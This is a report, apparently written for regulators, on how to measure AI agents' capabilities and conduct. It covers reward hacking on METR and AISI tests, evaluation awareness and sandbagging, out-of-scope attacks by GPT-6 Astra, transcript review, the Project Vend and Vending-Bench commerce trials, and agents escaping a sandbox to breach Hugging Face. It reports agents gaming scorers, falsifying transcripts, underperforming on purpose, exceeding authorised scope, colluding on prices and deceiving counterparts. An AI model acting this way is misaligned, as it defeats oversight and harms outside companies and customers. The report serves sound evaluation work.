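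AISI's hardest network test shows that a result can understate a model's ability and still exaggerate the danger to a real company. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the method in the previous section, 12 successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

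But that minimum applies only to the simulated network. No security staff were watching for intruders, some protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. A well-defended company might be much harder to break into.

### When an agent cheats

Reward hacking can inflate a score by an unknown amount. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

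| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate says almost nothing.

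Each rule rests on an assumption about what Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Even leaving them out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those runs as on comparable ones. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

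METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but it relies partly on data from the company whose model was being tested and partly on the assumption that Sol is a typical step in the trend. A regulator who repeats the conclusion should not present it as a result of the time horizon test.

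Other models besides Sol have tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked did so in some of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends on training methods as well as ability. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

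Cheating can show real skill. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, that is evidence that it can break into computer systems, which matters to a regulator concerned about hacking. But it is poor evidence that the agent can do the software work the task was meant to measure.

A regulator should ask to see an agent's score under all three rules. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs honestly, cheats in 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluators leave them out (50 of 80) and 70% if they count as successes. Cheating hardly affects the result if the three scores are close, but if they are as far apart as Sol's time horizons, the evaluators have not measured the agent's ability.

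The regulator should also ask which tasks the agent cheated on and how the evaluators looked for cheating, and request the transcripts of the runs they flagged. The exact instructions matter too, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a model cheats. The best remedy is usually to repair the faulty tasks and run them again.

### When an agent recognises the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure evaluation awareness during one experimental training run. The rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That figure excludes any awareness the model didn't show, so the true rate may have been higher. Because it comes from a single training run, it can't be taken as the rate for models on sale.

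Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is less exact. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam goes further, warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe no one is watching or controlling them.

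It is difficult to hide from an agent that it is being tested. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite initial measures to prevent this.

The App Store researchers told their agent about the test, but this mattered little because knowing about a test usually distorts results on propensity (what a model tends to do) more than results on capability (what it can do). For example, a model that knows someone is testing its honesty can behave honestly until the test is over.

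The main exception is sandbagging. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could fail it on purpose. Awareness of being tested might also raise a capability score, because an agent that considers how its work will be marked may find a way to cheat.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave well to pass a propensity test, or it may behave worse than usual because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Alarming behaviour in a test may therefore overstate the danger, although it still shows that the model will behave that way under some conditions.

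Evaluators can try to measure the effect by removing clues and seeing whether behaviour changes. With access to a model's internal workings, they can also suppress the signals linked to awareness and run the test again. Commenters in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, say that suppressing these signals may also make the model less intelligent, but they think a careful controlled experiment could separate the two effects. One of them points out that developers will not necessarily do this for every test, so a regulator should ask which results a developer has checked this way.

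### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging and weak elicitation both lower a model's score, so evaluators cannot tell them apart from the score alone. A sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability, perhaps because it has inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions or further training. A better scaffold may not help if the model keeps underperforming on purpose.

One warning sign is a model that fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind. Another is a model that does badly in a formal test of a skill it uses well in ordinary work. Neither proves that the model is underperforming on purpose. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, and this need not be deliberate.

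A stronger check is to train the model briefly on the tasks it failed. If it improves sharply after seeing a few correct answers, it probably had most of the ability already. AISI tested ten detection methods in an auditing game published in December 2025. One team prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed ("sandbagged"), and auditors could not reliably pick those out. Training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from improvement alone.

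If training reveals a dangerous ability, the model has it, whether or not the earlier failure was deliberate. The reason for the failure therefore matters less to a regulator than it might seem.

At present, weak elicitation is probably the more common cause of a surprisingly low score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs are not gaming their tasks for long-term goals. His judgement is about today's models and could soon be out of date. If a highly capable model's release depends on the claim that it lacks some dangerous skill, the regulator should insist on the training check, even though the check requires deeper access than most outside evaluators have.

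### Measuring what an agent tends to do

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether agents stay within the limits of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The test ran in a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off.

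To check whether unclear instructions were to blame, AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks outside that scope. Astra had also often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. So some of the attacks look more like a convenient reading of a vague answer than open defiance. Companies that deploy agents should care about both, because vague answers are common in ordinary work.

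The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in normal use. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, and the public version of Astra has safeguards that the tested version lacked. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. That possibility is enough to justify restricting what the agent can access, even without knowing the exact rate.

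The two models ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, and calls Astra its most aligned model. OpenAI based the test on the July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Both results may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a developer can train a model against a failure it knows about, so a perfect score on a test modelled on that failure provides little reassurance about other failures. AISI's test also drew on earlier incidents, and the institute warns that evaluators still need ways to spot failures that no previous model has shown.

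The conflict is a good reason not to accept any single figure as a model's propensity. An official should ask for the number of runs, the full instructions, and results from several situations, including some the developer did not design. A ranking of two models that holds in every situation is much more convincing than a large gap in one.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Since good and bad behaviour would both be grounds for concern, behaviour alone seems unable to settle the question. METR's answer is to look at how the developer trained and monitored the model, which a test before release cannot reveal.

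### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review is the main check on all four problems. A transcript can show that the agent ran out of tokens, had a broken tool, looked up the answer or wrote that the task seemed artificial. Review can also uncover software faults in the test, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists among the things a pass rate can hide. AISI staff review transcripts before publishing capability results, to make sure cheating has not inflated them.

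The most obvious difficulty is volume. Pilditch and colleagues describe a run in which one of the research agents discussed earlier produced about 13 million tokens. The main agent had delegated work to 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need around four months to read it all, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token.

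Their tool, Transect, released in October 2026, puts a run on a single timeline. It records facts such as token use, messages from people and the launch of sub-agents, and has a language model label what the agent was doing at each point. Every label links to the relevant passage in the transcript, so a reviewer can check it. In this run, about three-quarters of the tokens used for new work went to writing the paper and reviewing the draft, and only about 22,000 of 14.5 million went to devising a solution. The model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs "hypothesising".

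That may help to explain why the human reviewers found the agent's paper weak. But Pilditch and colleagues caution that either the agent did little thinking about new ideas, or the labelling model may have missed such thinking because it could give each output only one main label. They call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. AISI likewise describes the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

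Agreement between repeated labels also does not show that they are right. The labelling model, Claude Opus 4.7, read each output five times and gave the same research label every time for 81.7% of them, but it could have made the same mistake each time. It also came from the same family as the agent, so the two might share blind spots. The proper test is to compare the labels with those of human experts who have not seen the model's answers.

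Errors by automated reviewers matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it will flag 40 of them and 19 honest ones, and miss 10. If only 5 runs involve cheating, it will flag 4 of them and about 20 honest ones, so most of the flags will be wrong. People should therefore check the flagged runs before anyone reports a rate. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they read 59 and all are clean, the share of unflagged runs that involve cheating is probably below 5%.

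A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but reviewers cannot assume that it is complete or faithful. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers should base their conclusions mainly on what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, and use the reasoning to decide where to look. If the log shows a forbidden action, they should still treat it as a violation even when the reasoning gives an innocent explanation.

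Methods that bring out more of an agent's ability can also make its runs harder to review. Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that carries the model's private reasoning from move to move in a form ARC Prize cannot see, and 62.7% with one that relies on visible notes. Evaluators who can't get access to the hidden reasoning may have to run both, the first to find out how much the agent can do and the second to study how it does it.

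## Trials in which agents buy, sell and negotiate

Before letting an agent handle other people's money, an official needs to know whether it can transact without anyone approving each purchase or rescuing it from a bad deal. Transcripts help to answer this. Trials with real money also produce evidence that coding tests rarely do, because every transaction involves another party and usually leaves a bank record.

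### What to count

Reports of these trials tend to lead with profit, but an agent can make a profit while breaking rules, cheating customers or relying on constant help. A useful report covers six measures.

| Measure | How to count it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completed transactions | Share of requests that ended with the right goods at the right price and time | Requests the agent ignored, if nobody logged them |
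| Wrong or unauthorised transactions | Mistakes within the agent's permissions, and deals outside them, reported separately | Errors that customers never noticed |
| Money gained or lost | Change in cash after refunds, unpaid bills, model fees and staff time | A rare, large loss that has not happened yet |
| Commitments made without authority | Contracts, promises and job offers that nobody had permitted | Anything agreed outside the logged channels |
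| Resistance to manipulation | Share of deliberate attempts to cheat the agent that fail, and the loss from each success | Tricks that nobody tried |
| Interventions per hundred transactions | Every approval, correction or rescue by a person | Help given before the trial began |

When staff intervene in a trial, the other figures reflect their work as well as the agent's. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 purchases, staff stop 20 bad ones before payment, and another 30 bad ones go through. The company can truthfully report that about 3% of completed purchases were wrong (30 of 980). Without the staff, 5% would have been wrong (50 of 1,000), which is the relevant figure for unattended use.

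### A shop in Anthropic's office

The best-known live trial began as a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius ran the shop for about a month in 2025, using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the shelves. The agent's email tool could not send real messages, so Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without the agent's knowledge.

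Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to supply harmful items, but it ran the shop badly. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had invented. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods, and when tungsten cubes became popular with them, it offered prices without checking its costs. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The shop lost money overall, though Anthropic published the loss only as a chart.

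Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a larger business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic says loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and considers these checks one of the most effective changes.

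Another change was an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash, which had the same underlying model as Claudius and many of the same blind spots. A company that offers a second agent as its safeguard should therefore have to show that the two don't make the same mistakes.

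Staff still got the agents to agree to things they had no authority to do. Claudius offered one employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the system at Anthropic's invitation, did more damage. One faked board minutes suspending Cash's power to approve decisions. Futurism reports that the agent, which started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

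The improvement between phases was probably real, but the trial can't show what caused it, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions, and its employees also grew tired of haggling. Neither phase tested unattended trading. In phase two, Claudius still couldn't make payments itself, a restriction meant to ensure that it always checked with a person before buying. Anthropic says the agents needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of trouble with customers, but doesn't say how many times people intervened. Project Vend is good evidence that an agent can do much of a shopkeeper's work under supervision, and that determined customers can exploit it.

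### The simulated version

Andon Labs had built a simulation of the same business before the office shop opened. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine, and charged it a fee of $2 a day. The agent found products, emailed suppliers and set prices. Another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of goods. Each model had five runs. The score was net worth, defined as cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

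Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee. The one person who tried the task ended with a net worth of $844, including the original $500. This is a weak human baseline because the participant played for five hours and completed only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average.

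The scoring also overstated the agents' success by counting unsold stock, which made up much of their wealth. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than the original $500 in cash. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the cash left after a simulated year. It also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, but it calculated this figure rather than measuring it with a human player.

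Claude Opus 5 led the newer test in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed, or about 18% of that estimate. That average could come from five similar runs, or from one excellent run and four poor ones, so an official should ask for all five results.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which agents operate rival machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the final balances in a round that July were about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* instead give $11,182 as Opus 5's result against competitors. TechFeed's version is more likely to be right, because the solo test is scored as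 a five-run average.

These simulations give more reason to worry about the agents' conduct than to be impressed by their earnings. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and broke agreements with rivals. Vending Times adds that the agents began coordinating prices, and that Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is an unusual kind of misconduct, however, because customers benefit when the agreement collapses. The agents' task was also to finish with as much money as possible, so the scoring rewarded some of this behaviour. It is unclear whether they knew they were in an experiment.

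Agents that earn more in a trial can behave worse, so a regulator who compares only their profits may prefer the wrong model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model made less money than its predecessors but behaved better, with less price-fixing and none of the deception seen earlier. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier misconduct.

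*AutoVend* (October 2026) is a harder simulation, in which one agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices, homes and other places, and pays for every visit to restock them from a shared warehouse. It compares AI agents with a simple rule-based method of controlling stock, and four of the five agents tested did worse than that method. Anyone who claims that an agent can run a business should compare it with ordinary software of this kind, which is cheaper and easier to inspect.

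### Agents on both sides of the deal

A shopkeeping agent mostly deals with people, but agents may increasingly deal with each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. Some agents represent customers, who want, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking. Others represent businesses and know their menus and prices. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers know exactly what each customer wants and can calculate the best deal the agent could have got.

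The best models came close to the ideal result only when the search tool worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. In a real market, businesses would soon learn to answer quickly instead of improving what they sell. Bansal and colleagues also tried to manipulate the agents and reported vulnerabilities across models.

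The bias would be hard to detect from transaction records. If an agent pays $18 for an acceptable meal when a better one was available for $14, the payment is authorised, the food arrives and the customer may be happy. Evaluators have to compare the deal with the offers the agent passed over.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found something similar when agents traded real belongings. Each of 69 employees had an agent with a $100 budget. Each person said in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated over Slack with no human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

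Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods from only one version. In two versions, the company secretly gave some participants the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

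Participants rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The sample is too small to prove that customers can never tell a strong agent from a weak one. But together with the fairness ratings, the result is a good reason not to treat customers' satisfaction as proof that an agent got them a fair price.

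Project Deal comes closer than Project Vend to unattended trading because its agents made deals without human approval. But the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and later handed over the goods in person, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Anthropic says that agents in real commerce should not work with so little supervision.

### Why one good month says little

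Suppose that each month an agent has a 90% chance of making $200 and a 10% chance of losing $3,000 because a customer tricks it or it buys a lot of stock it can't sell. On average it loses $120 a month (0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $3,000). Yet there is a 53% chance that six months in a row will be profitable (0.9^6). An investigator would need to watch for 29 months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

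Losses of this sort are realistic. The metal cubes caused the worst fall in net worth in Project Vend. In the first Vending-Bench, Sonnet had the highest average net worth but increased it in only three of its five runs, while the second-best model, o3-mini, did so in four.

Running 29 shops for a month is a quick solution only if the shops fail independently. If they all use the same model and a trick that fools it spreads online, they may all have their bad month together. It is better to try to cause a bad month deliberately, by paying people to cheat the agent and by simulating late deliveries, false invoices and sudden price changes. The investigator can then estimate how large the losses might be, but not how often they would occur in ordinary trade.

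### Simulation, live trial or ordinary use

| | Simulation | Live trial with capped spending | Ordinary commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | High: evaluators set the conditions and can repeat them | Moderate: evaluators set the limits but not what other people do | Low: the agent, its customers and prices all change |
| Realism | Limited: software usually plays the people | High, though participants may know it is a trial | Complete |
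| Sample size | Many runs, if the budget allows | Often one business for weeks or months | Potentially millions of transactions, if outsiders can see the records |
| Risk to outsiders | Very low while the agent stays inside the simulation | Limited, if the caps cover contracts as well as payments | Highest |

Simulations are best for comparing agents and testing situations too dangerous or rare to arrange with real money. A live trial can reveal situations that the designers of a simulation did not think of, such as employees wanting tungsten cubes or proposing illegal onion contracts. Commercial use provides enough transactions to estimate how often rare errors occur, but by then those errors harm customers.

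Commercial use is already starting. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. The existence of these businesses is poor evidence of reliability unless their owners also disclose the losses and how much help the agents get from humans.

Before accepting that an agent can handle transactions unattended, a regulator should want good results in repeated simulations, including hostile ones, followed by a live trial without routine approvals. The trial should use the same kinds of purchase and the same limits as the service customers will get, and be large enough to support the claim. As calculated earlier, 59 flawless purchases are consistent with an error rate of 5%, so a small trial can justify only small spending limits.

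### Records that outsiders can check

An agent's own account of its finances is not good enough evidence. Seymour Cash made a small arithmetic error in a message that was meant to be a management report. It gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80.

Bank and card statements are much better evidence, if the bank sends them directly to the investigator. They show how much money moved, when and to whom. The company should name every account in advance, or it could run ten shops and show only the statements of the most profitable one.

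Records from suppliers and customers can confirm what the agent ordered and what arrived. They can also reveal problems that don't appear in the company's bank records. For example, if a customer paid into the account that Claudius invented, only the customer's records would show the payment. But the supplier or customer has to be independent of the trial. Andon Labs' invoices would have been weak confirmation of the first phase of Project Vend, because Andon Labs was both the wholesaler and a partner in the experiment.

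A signed authorisation can show what an agent had permission to do. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues explain that AP2 handles payments started by agents through cryptographically signed "mandates". A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text. In the earlier dishwasher pump example, a signed record could show that the household authorised one pump for under $60. If the agent had also bought a monthly subscription, an investigator could see that the authorisation did not cover it.

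An investigator can pick 50 payments at random from the bank statement and look for the authorisation and the supplier's record of each. This finds payments that nobody approved. Starting instead from the suppliers' and customers' records finds deals that the company left out. Both checks are necessary, and neither relies on the developer's summary.

Even if the records match perfectly, they prove only what someone authorised, bought and paid for. They do not show why the agent chose one supplier over another, or whether an employee made the choice and typed the order. A signature does not prove that a person read the terms, and if the company's software holds the key, it may show only that the software approved its own request. Investigators still need transcripts, staff messages and access logs to learn the agent's reasons and identify any human help. They also need the messages to find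 commitments that have not yet cost anything, such as Claudius's job offer and onion contract, which would not have appeared on a bank statement.

### Running a live trial responsibly

Live trials put other people's time and money at risk, so the organisers need consent from everyone who takes part. Participants should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can spend or promise, and who will compensate them if it makes a mistake. Project Deal's participants agreed to let agents trade for them, but did not know that some would get a weaker agent. Withholding this was fairly harmless because the sums were small and the participants were willing colleagues. In trials with members of the public, the organisers should at least say that agents may differ in quality, and repay any losses.

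The bank or card issuer should enforce spending caps, because the agent might ignore an instruction to limit its spending, or a customer might talk it out of following one. The organisers can then calculate the most they could lose. If the limit is $100 per purchase and 20 purchases a day, and someone checks the account every two days, the agent could spend $4,000 before anyone notices.

A cap on an agent's payments does not limit the contracts it can agree to. The onion deal was for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, and the shop would have paid the difference if the price rose. If the price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260, and more if it had risen further. Organisers should therefore tell suppliers and customers in writing which agreements need a person's signature.

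They also need a way to stop the trial. In Project Vend, Claudius once announced that an employee had been elected the company's actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. One named person should be able to freeze the card, shut off the agent's accounts and tell customers what happened, and should practise this before the trial starts. The plan should say which events require stopping the trial, such as any payment outside the agent's authority. It should also say who will deal with unfinished orders and refunds, because customers may be left without either their goods or their money if the agent stops responding.

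Finally, evaluators should tell shops, payment companies and other platforms about a trial before an agent starts using their services, and give them a telephone number for someone who can stop it. A warned platform might treat the agent differently, which would spoil the test, but evaluators can reduce this problem by telling the platform's security team and not the staff who handle individual requests. The App Store researchers warned Apple before publishing their results. Earlier notice would also let a platform refuse, and it should have that choice when an experiment would take up its reviewers' time or put its customers' money at risk.

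## What incident reports and usage records can show

Planned tests and trials cover only the situations that somebody thought to arrange. Incident reports describe what agents did in unplanned situations, sometimes to people who had never agreed to take part. They are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen outside a simulation. But they rarely include how often nothing went wrong in similar situations, and they cover only what somebody noticed and disclosed.

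Suppose reported incidents double from 5 one year to 10 the next. If agents carried out 1 million runs in the first year and 10 million in the second, the reported rate fell from 5 per million to 1 per million. If the number of runs stayed the same but companies noticed twice the share of incidents, the agents' behaviour may not have changed.

Even the count of incidents may be wrong, because one event can be recorded more than once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents that has at least three entries for one event of July 2026: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026).

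### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages on an internal service for installing software, and later used it to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they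 got into parts of its production systems and copied some private data.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

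### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with dates for most of the important events. The table combines them with METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then gained internet access | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the staff who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
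| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that they need not stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service, over which they had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found, and restarted its tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
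| 19 July | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after it began, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. OpenAI did not describe the message boards publicly until a conference talk on 5 August, 85 days after the first message (Fortune, 2026).

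OpenAI also needed some luck to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, or had attacked a firm that never noticed, OpenAI could easily have missed the connection. This is a good reason to treat any count of known incidents as a minimum.

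Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

### What outsiders learned from the transcripts

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. (The next section covers the terms on which such investigators work.)

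Their most useful findings are about why the agents joined the attack, which server logs alone could not have shown. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

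Agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found clear signs of false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All of these were small and obvious tests. In every case, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs or runs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, and checking it was outside the investigation's scope.

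METR checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the message board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Officials can ask for the same check in any investigation where one set of records should match another.

METR's findings have two serious limits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the safeguards, or whether the agents would have done something worse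 in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

### How many agents would have joined?

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. That percentage covers only those agents, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's agents will attack a company when they get the chance.

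The figure leaves out every agent that never found the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number as commercially sensitive. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or about 1.2% of 60,000. These lower percentages don't show that the other agents would have refused, because most of them probably never faced the choice.

The 533 agents also read the same messages and took assignments from the same few coordinators, so their joining together is more like one event than 533 independent ones. To learn how often such groups turn to attacks, an investigator would need to study many separate groups of agents, including groups that found a way to communicate and did nothing harmful with it.

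The UK's AI Security Institute has published a figure with a clearer denominator. In 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. About 8% of runs therefore included at least one unsanctioned action (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, but that overstates the share of runs affected because some runs included more than one unsanctioned action. The 8% applies only to those tests and can't be used to estimate how often agents doing office work would take such actions.

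### A badly built test or a badly behaved agent?

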